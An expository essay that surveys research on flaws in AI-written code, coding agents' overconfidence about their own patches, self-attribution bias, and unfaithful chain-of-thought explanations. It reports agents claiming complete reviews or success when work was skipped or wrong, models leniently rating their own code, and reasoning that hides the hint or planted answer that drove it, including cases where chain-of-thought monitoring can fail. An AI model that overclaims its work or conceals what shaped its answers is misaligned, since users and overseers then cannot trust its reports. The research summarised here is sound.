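Training data probably explains which flaws models write. Most C code on the internet leaves out the check on the multiplication, as Blain and Noiseux point out, and a model that learned from it will tend to leave it out too. This would also explain why different models make broadly the same errors, as they did in an analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). At least 62 per cent of those programs were vulnerable.

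Bad examples in the training data would explain the flawed code, but models presumably learn to find the flaw when reviewing code from the security advisories and explanations of overflow in the same data. A model trained to continue text in a likely way may therefore leave out the check when it writes ordinary code, and mention it when the preceding text looks like a security review.

Flaws of omission make the problem worse. In the memory example, every line the model writes is normal and correct in most programs, and the mistake is a missing line. A model writing one token at a time may never reach a point where the next token looks wrong. Conventional scanners have a similar difficulty because they mostly search for dangerous patterns. Those Rahman and colleagues tried raised a relevant alarm on 15 per cent of the insecure programs and 12 per cent of the secure ones.

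A security review may help because it directs attention to what ought to be in the code. But omission can't be the whole explanation, since models also write `eval`, a dangerous call that is visible in the code. The evidence that asking for an audit reveals missing checks is also weaker than the evidence that it reveals dangerous calls, because Rahman and colleagues labeled the flawed statements in the models' programs using conventional scanners, which are poor at spotting omissions.

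A model may contain some information about a flaw while it is writing the code. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, for secure and insecure versions of the same code. They used the average difference as a direction associated with security. In a password example, the activations for the insecure code pointed away from that direction. Adding the direction to the activations while the model wrote could turn an unsafe database query into a safe one.

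Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often aware of flaws as they write them. "Aware" may be too strong, since the experiments show only that the models contain information about the flaws and that researchers can make this information affect the output. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters. *DeepGuard* (2026) adds that the signal separating vulnerable from secure code is strongest in a model's middle-to-upper layers and fades towards the output, which may help explain why the signal has so little effect on what the model writes.

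How much a separate review can add also depends on how much the model checks its code before delivering it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested whether programs worked, not whether they were secure, and found that one coding model benefited from reviewing its own draft but another did not. The most likely reason it gives is that the second model had already checked more while writing the draft.

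## Coding agents asked whether their own patches work

Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug usually wants to know whether the patch (the agent's changes to the code) works. This question is broader than the one in a security review, where the reviewer knows what kind of fault to look for. One way to find out whether a patch works is to ask the agent for a probability. If the estimates were accurate enough, a team could merge the patches rated 95 per cent and have someone check those rated 40 per cent.

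### Ten patches rated 80 per cent

An agent is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match its actual success rates. Suppose an agent writes ten patches and gives each an 80 per cent chance of working, but only three work. The agent has overestimated its success rate by 50 percentage points.

Discrimination is the ability to rate working patches above failing ones. As with the protein scores, AUROC measures it as the share of working-failing pairs ranked correctly, with a tie counted as half. Three working patches and seven failing ones make 21 pairs. All are ties, so the AUROC is 10.5/21, or 0.5, which is chance level.

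Other ratings of the same ten patches would give different results:

| Ratings | Average rating | Overestimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 80% | 50 points | 0.5 |
| 30% for all ten | 30% | none | 0.5 |
| 87% for the three that work, 77% for the others | 80% | 50 points | 1.0 |

If 30 per cent of patches work, an agent that rates every patch at 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which ones to merge. An agent that rates working patches at 87 per cent and broken ones at 77 is badly overconfident, but a user who merged only patches rated above 80 would never merge a broken one. Overconfidence is also easier to correct, because anyone with a record of past outcomes can convert inflated ratings into realistic ones, whereas no conversion can separate patches that all have the same rating.

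### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both properties on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems with tests for grading solutions. On average, a task requires changing 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote patches, and a separate instance of the same model estimated each patch's chance of success. The second instance could read the code but not run it, and it had no access to the first instance's internal computations.

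After writing their patches, the models predicted average success rates of 73, 77 and 61 per cent, but the true rates were 35, 22 and 27 per cent. Nearly all the large errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failing patches put the chance of success at 70 per cent or higher, while only 11 per cent of the estimates for working patches put it below 30 per cent.

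| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate before any code | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overestimate after an ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overestimate after a search for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before any code | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

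The estimates made before any code existed used only the problem description and the repository, yet for all three models they distinguished working patches from failing ones slightly better than the ordinary reviews did. The differences are not statistically significant, and Claude's 0.64 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.49 to 0.78, so it may be no better than chance. Still, a reviewer who has seen the patch should do clearly better than one who hasn't, and there is no sign of that.

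Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the model reviewing it. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before any code was written, the model gave a 45 per cent chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. The model that reviewed the finished patch found its logic sound and gave it an 82 per cent chance of working, but the patch failed.

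Another possible explanation is that the models mostly judge how hard a task is, which they can do without a patch. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separated recognizing a hard task from recognizing a bad attempt by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, which keeps difficulty constant. A small Qwen model, trained on the outcomes of its own attempts at simulated household tasks, could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. If models reviewing finished patches also rely mainly on difficulty, seeing the patch does little to improve their predictions.

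Estimates made partway through the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, below its true success rate. But its estimates fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on attempts that failed (38 points), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was an exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

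Agents that search the web to answer difficult questions are similarly weak at judging their work partway through, but they judge the finished work much better. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Step Matters* that the final stated confidence of five open-weight models had an average AUROC of 0.85, while no measure they tried exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence was about a search they did not finish. Their final confidence may be more informative than a coding agent's because an answer that fits every clue in a question is fairly easy to recognise.

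### A patch rated 85 per cent and 25 per cent

Kaddour and colleagues also prompted reviewers to look for bugs, including edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail, before estimating the chance that it was correct. The ordinary prompt contained only the request for an estimate.

One task was to add an identifier to the search results of the online catalogue OpenLibrary that links a book to its entry in the digital library Project Runeberg. The agent's one-line patch added the identifier to the list of fields that OpenLibrary requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer noted that the catalogue handles other identifiers the same way and gave the patch 85 per cent.

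The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further. After the search engine replies, a function called `get_doc` builds the result the user sees, copying only certain fields. The new identifier was not among them, so OpenLibrary would fetch it and then leave it out of the result. This reviewer gave the patch a 25 per cent chance of working, and it failed.

The ordinary reviewer checked a line that was correct, but the fault was in a function that the patch did not change, much like the missing size check in the memory example. Searching for bugs doesn't always uncover such faults, though. In the paper's opening example, the bug-hunting reviewer had only minor concerns and estimated an 85 per cent chance that the patch worked, but it failed.

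### Whether the search for bugs adds information

Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, by between 13 and 15 points compared with an ordinary review. This could happen even if the search found nothing, because when most patches fail, any instruction that lowers a reviewer's ratings will improve its calibration. If the agent with ten patches lowered every rating from 80 to 65 per cent, its overestimate would shrink from 50 points to 35, but the ratings still wouldn't distinguish the three patches that work from the seven that fail.

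Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on working and failing patches, to see whether the models had found real faults or had just lowered all their estimates. GPT's estimates fell about equally, by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones. Gemini's fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, so these two models seem to have found some of the real faults. But with so few patches, neither difference is statistically significant.

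They also tried correcting GPT's ordinary estimates with Platt scaling, which needs no second review. It converts a stated estimate *s* into a new probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*)))

with *a* and *b* chosen to fit known outcomes. As long as *a* is positive, a higher *s* always gives a higher *p*, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. The average gap between stated and actual success rates, taken over groups of patches with similar ratings, was 0.01 after scaling and 0.30 after the search for bugs. The scaled estimates are much better calibrated, but since GPT's ratings hardly separate good patches from bad ones, they probably amount to saying "about 35 per cent" nearly every time.

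Criticism from a user can have the same uniform effect. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which users complained about a patch without giving an example of a failure. The models' confidence fell by roughly the same amount on requirements that the patch met and on those it did not, though the strongest models lost more confidence on the ones it met.

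Asking several models is no safeguard either. Before any code existed, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed on whether the attempt would succeed or fail for 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. After the search for bugs, they agreed on 44 per cent of tasks, and 38 per cent of those predictions were right.

### The same patch presented as the model's own

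Kaddour and colleagues used 25 tasks to test whether models favour their own patches. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74 per cent chance of working and Gemini's 51 per cent, while Gemini gave its own patches 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent. GPT's patches did work more often, so both models may have been responding partly to quality.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, removed this problem by holding the patch fixed and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. Models wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, an older and generally easier relative of SWE-bench Pro, and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale. The project's own tests decided which patches worked. The ratings came from three arrangements:

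- In the baseline, the patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- In the same-turn arrangement, the model writes the patch and rates it within one reply.
- In the previous-turn arrangement, the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.89 in the same-turn condition and 0.92 in the previous-turn condition.

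Discrimination fell because the bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones. Suppose the three working patches are rated 8, 8 and 9, and the seven failing ones are all rated 6 or less, so the AUROC is 1.0. Adding a point to every rating would not change the AUROC. But if only two of the failing patches rise to 8, each ties with two working patches and stays below the third, and the AUROC drops to 19/21, or about 0.90.

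When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the arrangement of the conversation does not produce the effect by itself. Across the ten models Khullar and colleagues tested, inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model rated what it had actually written. A developer who tests a reviewer on another model's patches could therefore miss the problem.

Telling the model who wrote a patch also had little effect. In a related test with insecure patches, the prompt attributed the patch either to the model itself or to another model. The average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues conclude that producing the work creates a kind of commitment, and that merely telling the model it wrote the work does not. An easy remedy is for the developer to paste the patch into a new conversation and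 ask there.

### Near-chance and near-perfect discrimination

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, ordinary reviews of finished patches had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, while Khullar and colleagues' baseline reached 0.99. Self-attribution bias can't explain the gap, because Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also saw the patches in a fresh conversation, as in Khullar and colleagues' baseline.

The rating scale doesn't explain the difference either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. More of the difference probably comes from the patches. A typical problem in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people have screened for fairness, needs a change of seven lines in one file, whereas the SWE-bench Pro tasks averaged 107 lines across four files. Khullar and colleagues' models also wrote each patch in one pass, so a patch may fail for a reason that is easy to spot, such as a call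 to a function that doesn't exist. An agent that can run its code will usually fix such errors before it stops, so the remaining faults are harder to see. Protein designers found the same effect when they re-scored designs already selected by score.

Khullar and colleagues kept only problems that an older model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to solve, to get plausible mistakes. That should have made the rating harder, although some of those problems may have been easy for GPT-5.

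Other measurements fall between these two. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models state their confidence at the end of their work on SWE-bench Verified, and found AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.83. The models gave these ratings in the same reply as the work, the arrangement in which GPT-5 was worst at telling correct patches from incorrect ones. Performance also depends on the task. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports that the same Qwen coding model judged its own programs with a balanced accuracy of 74 per cent on one set of problems and 58 per cent on another, where guessing would give 50.

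No single figure describes how well a model can tell whether its own code works. The 0.99 probably holds for short patches with obvious faults. For long patches that an agent has already revised until they look right, I expect results much closer to those of Kaddour and colleagues.

### Agents that almost always report success

Many agents never give a probability and simply say that the job is done. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of office tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. The agents had to write code to carry out instructions such as filling two customers' orders for chairs within a budget. They did well on simple tasks and broke down as the number of constraints grew, but they almost always reported success. (The paper gives no count.)

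In one task, company policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but the agent's code checked whether the vendor's name contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". That code runs without errors but can pick a foreign company.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the agents' overconfidence to the feedback they receive. A misspelt field name produces an error message, so the agent fixes it, but an order from the wrong country produces no message. An agent that treats the absence of errors as success will therefore judge its code correctly but fail to notice that the order is wrong.

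Agents can write their own tests to get more feedback, but a test covers only what its author thought of. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages. When an agent's last self-written test passed, the stage also passed the hidden tests 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50.4 per cent for all stages. Passing the project's own tests is better evidence. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that 72 per cent of a Qwen model's patches were correct when the model had run the file that holds the hidden tests and seen it pass.

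An agent may also misreport what it did, though it could check its own record of actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. In 68 per cent of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80 per cent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents may do this less on shorter jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations in small repositories, and most never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut.

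### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models write much better code, but they have not become correspondingly better at judging finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on requests from the histories of 140 real software projects. For each model, they collected 109 wrong solutions and paired each with a correct one from the same model for the same request. All ten models then reviewed the code without knowing which model had written it. They could run the code and write tests, and had to accept or reject each solution. On average, they were right 53 per cent of the time.

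| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 7% |

GPT-6 Astra rejects wrong code more often than the other models do, but it rejects correct code almost as often, so its strictness is another uniform shift toward rejection. For an accept-or-reject verdict, the AUROC is the average of the share of correct code accepted and the share of wrong code rejected. It is about 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra, similar to what Kaddour and colleagues found with older models.

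The pairing makes this test unusually hard because a reviewer cannot score higher by knowing which requests are difficult, though that knowledge would help in real use. It also makes this the fairest test of whether a model can see what is wrong with a particular piece of code.

The three OpenAI models judged their own code more leniently, even though Cuadron and Gupta had removed every mark of authorship. They accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong solutions, compared with 37 to 52 per cent of other models', and rejected fewer of their own correct ones. This differs from self-attribution bias because nothing in the conversation presented the code as theirs. Perhaps a reviewer that reads an ambiguous request the same way as the author will find the author's solution reasonable, whether or not it passes the tests.

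Shen, Zhang and Wang's *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports somewhat better results. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches to Django, a tool for building websites. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter test. Across all settings, the models rejected 41 per cent of the wrong patches and 9 per cent of the correct ones. More effort helped. Opus 5.5 accepted 67 per cent of the wrong patches at its low setting and 45 per cent at high, the lowest rate for any model at any setting. Some of those acceptances may be defensible, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the stricter test may check something the request did not ask for.

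### What a success probability leaves out

In these experiments, a patch fails if it fails any of the required tests. A patch that crashes every time the program starts and one that loses a single field from a few records both count as failures, and a perfect estimator would give both a near-zero chance of passing. A user would notice the crash within a minute but might not notice the missing field for a year. The estimate doesn't show under what conditions a patch fails or what happens when it does.

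An estimate can also improve without any knowledge of the patch's faults. Zhang and colleagues gave models a record of their own past attempts, graded by outside tests. For each new attempt, their method finds the 50 most similar past ones and averages their success rate with an estimate the model makes after reading the record. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.85. The outside grades were essential, because a record the models had graded themselves worked worse than one with no grades.

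Reviewers who have to give reasons can identify how a patch fails, which a percentage rating does not show. From the 25 per cent rating of the OpenLibrary patch, a programmer would learn only to be suspicious of it, but from the remark about `get_doc` they would learn which function to change. When the Claude 5.5 models rejected a wrong Django patch, they usually named the defect that the failing test checks. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the three models that wrote the reviews, judged whether the reviews named that defect, and no person checked their judgements.

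Cuadron and Gupta measured how much this kind of detail helps an agent repair its own work. When GPT-5.6 or Kimi K3 failed a request, they told the model only that verification had failed, and repeated the message after each unsuccessful repair. The share of failures repaired rose from 30 per cent after one round to between 54 and 59 per cent after eight. Naming the failing tests once led to about as many repairs as three rounds of the bare message.

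## Explanations that do not describe how the model reached its answer

A programmer can check a reported defect in a patch by running the code. A model's explanation of how it arrived at the patch is harder to check, because it is a claim about the model rather than the code. Researchers have to look inside the model or experiment on it, and they have often found that such explanations left out or misdescribed what produced the answer.

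### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises one of the clearest cases. Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered short questions. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and worked out how each feature affected later ones. In one question, they asked for the sum of 36 and 59 in a single word, and the model answered 95.

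Claude used two routes in parallel. One was approximate and ended in a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, and worked like a table entry saying that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The same feature was active when the model completed a journal citation, where the publication year depended on adding a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9. The model predicted 1995. To test the last-digit route, the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, and the prediction changed to 1998.

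They also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in school. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, Claude gave a plausible reason that was not the real one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide.

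The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it may have missed part of the process. Other models may add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles, much as someone could find the month six months after August by looking across a dial of the months.

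### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Claude gave its account of the sum after answering, but a chain of thought comes before the answer and could in principle be the process that produces it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to mention every internal calculation.

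They illustrate a violation with a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm. The long side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model might copy the 32 into its last step and present it as its own sum. The planted line would have caused the answer, but a reader of the reasoning would see only an addition error.

Researchers have used this idea since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on new questions and justified it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the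 time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the same study found that training on correct outcomes at first made the models acknowledge hints more often, but soon stopped helping.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. The score is then

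acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 answers it influenced, or 69.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model, so the rise is weak evidence that reasoning has become more honest.

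The scoring matters a great deal. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any telltale phrase as an acknowledgement, and asked three other models to vote on the replies without one:

| Hint | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
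| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint moves from second-lowest to highest. Models may often mention the professor and then claim they worked out the answer on their own, which the phrase search would accept but a stricter judge would not.

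A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in 28.6 per cent of their final answers. The open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but brevity could explain much of the gap, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

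A more basic objection is that leaving something out is different from misdescribing it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that any short narrative has to omit most of what a model computes, and that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when given more room to reason. The objection is fair when a reasoning text contributed to the answer and omits one influence. But under Barez and colleagues' definition, leaving out the factor that changed the answer is a failure, and it matters to anyone trying to predict what the model will do when that factor changes.

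### Removing or rewriting the reasoning

Another way to test faithfulness is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) remove the reasoning, reword it without changing its meaning, or replace it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem. A model that is just as likely to give the same answer without the reasoning probably didn't need it. If rewording changes the answer, the model may have been using the wording as a code. If unrelated text works equally well, the model may be working out the answer internally while it writes.

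For the first edit, let *p* be the probability of the answer after the original reasoning and *q* its probability with no reasoning. The score is

necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, necessity is 0.91. If both are 0.9, necessity is zero, as expected with post-hoc rationalisation, which is reasoning written to support an answer already settled. Liu and colleagues deliberately trained versions of a small model to show each problem, and the three scores distinguished them.

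But editing a model's reasoning can give misleading results. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) edited the reasoning that preceded correct answers from five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On questions about anachronisms, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. The models could evidently answer most of these questions without reasoning, yet they followed bad reasoning when given it. An experimenter who tried only the second edit might conclude that the original reasoning had produced the answer.

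### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also looked for the model's answer in its activations before it had written any reasoning. They recorded the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step" and averaged them separately for questions the model later answered yes and questions it later answered no. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction, then scored new questions by how closely their activations matched it. The AUROC measures how well this score separates the model's later yes answers from its no answers.

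| Task | Average accuracy gained by reasoning first | Average AUROC before any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, the models gained almost nothing from reasoning, and their answers were almost fully predictable before they reasoned. On logic, where AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across models, the models seem to work out more of the answer while reasoning. Cox and colleagues conclude that an answer is harder to predict in advance when the model needs to reason. The sports questions fit this conclusion less well, because reasoning helped about as much there as on logic, yet the answers were far easier to predict. A model may lean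 strongly toward an answer at the start and sometimes correct it through reasoning.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by pushing the activations along it while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. On one question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model at first answered correctly from a true premise. After a push towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the opposite answer. In other cases it stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

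The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly. Also, none of the five models had special training in long reasoning. In one model that had such training, a probe could partly predict the answer, but steering rarely changed it.

Models also work backwards from a suggested answer without any interference. In Anthropic's tracing study, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine unaided. The user suggested that the result was 4, and Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the derivation changed to match. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, Claude did the calculation, and a wrong suggestion didn't alter the result.

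Telling a model to ignore an answer it has been given may not help. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model a question and its answer and had it write the reasoning between them. They measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. When they told the model to keep the answer out of its reasoning, fewer words from the answer appeared, but the answer influenced the writing more. Having the model first write an outline of abstract steps worked better. An engineer who shows a model a finished design and asks for an unbiased account of the reasons for it may have the same problem.

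### Tasks the model cannot do without reasoning

Many of these failures involve questions that the model could answer without writing anything down. Chains of thought look more informative on harder tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. Its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper leaves a useful record of the multiplication, though not of everything they thought.

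This helps with difficult designs, since a model that has to calculate a beam's collapse load step by step will probably write the steps down. But a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out something that affected the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, October 2026) found this with a small Qwen model that chose among ten thyroid diagnoses. The study considered only cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so it could not have settled on that diagnosis beforehand.

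They then removed one fact about the patient and sampled the model's reasoning again, at least a thousand times in each condition. If the model is right with probability *a* when the fact is present and *b* when it is absent, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

(*a* − *b*) / *a*

If *a* is 50 per cent and *b* is 40 per cent, for example, the share is at least 20 per cent. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses, and a field in the record called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never used either fact, though it sometimes listed them along with the rest of the record.

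These facts might have affected only the model's final choice and not its reasoning. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning the model had written without being given the fact, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, and revealed the fact only for the final prediction. This reproduced about 7 per cent of the effect of the patient's sex and 14 per cent of the effect of the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, although a reader could not see it there.

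The result is compatible with METR's. To use a complicated clue, a model has to spend several steps on it, whereas a patient's sex can slightly alter many steps that are about other things. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning text to reveal an influence if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it. They tested only models with up to 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

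Looking inside the model does not yet solve the problem. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed internal concepts that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Some concepts that supported the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help an observer predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools they tried did better than reading the conversation alone.

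### The argument from unfaithful explanation to ignorance

Many researchers nevertheless rely on reasoning text to find out what went wrong in a model. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and it judged that 217 depended on the text being a true account of the model's computation. The experiments above give reason to doubt such methods. They may also seem to support a stronger conclusion about design:

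1. A model's account of why it chose a design often does not describe the process that produced the design.
2. Knowing how a design fails depends on knowing why it was chosen.
3. Therefore, the model often does not know how its design fails.

The first premise is reasonable, although most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and the rate could be quite different for real design work. The premise is also about what the model reports, and an incomplete final answer doesn't show that the model had no information about the influence. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, usually mentioned the hint in its reasoning but never in its final answer.

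The second premise is not true in general. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 misdescribes how it did the calculation, but it is a correct proof that 36 and 59 make 95. Anyone can check that proof without knowing how Claude adds, just as anyone can test the plastic bracket for creep without knowing why the designer chose it.

### A function whose fault is in the code

Karvonen and colleagues found a good example in a user's animation script. It contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that returned this value:

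`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

Suppose the function should return any whole number from `min` to `max`. `Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With a `min` of 2 and a `max` of 10, multiplying that number by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. One call in ten therefore returns 11, which is above `max`.

The same working shows which inputs make the function fail. For whole-number inputs, the results run from `min` to `min + max − 1`. If `min` is 1, this range is correct, so a programmer who tested the function by simulating a six-sided die would find nothing wrong. If `min` is 2 or more, some results are too high. If `min` is 0, the function never returns `max`. We can find both failure modes without knowing why the script's author wrote the line.

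When Google's Gemma 3 27B explained the script, it misstated the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` in 26 of 30 replies, usually as 2 to 9. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the inputs from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, it made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it. Knowing this helps predict which other code Gemma will misread, but it adds nothing to what the line of code already shows about how the function fails. Gemma's mistake was that it didn't follow the arithmetic, and even a perfectly accurate account of why it gave its answer would not have corrected the range.

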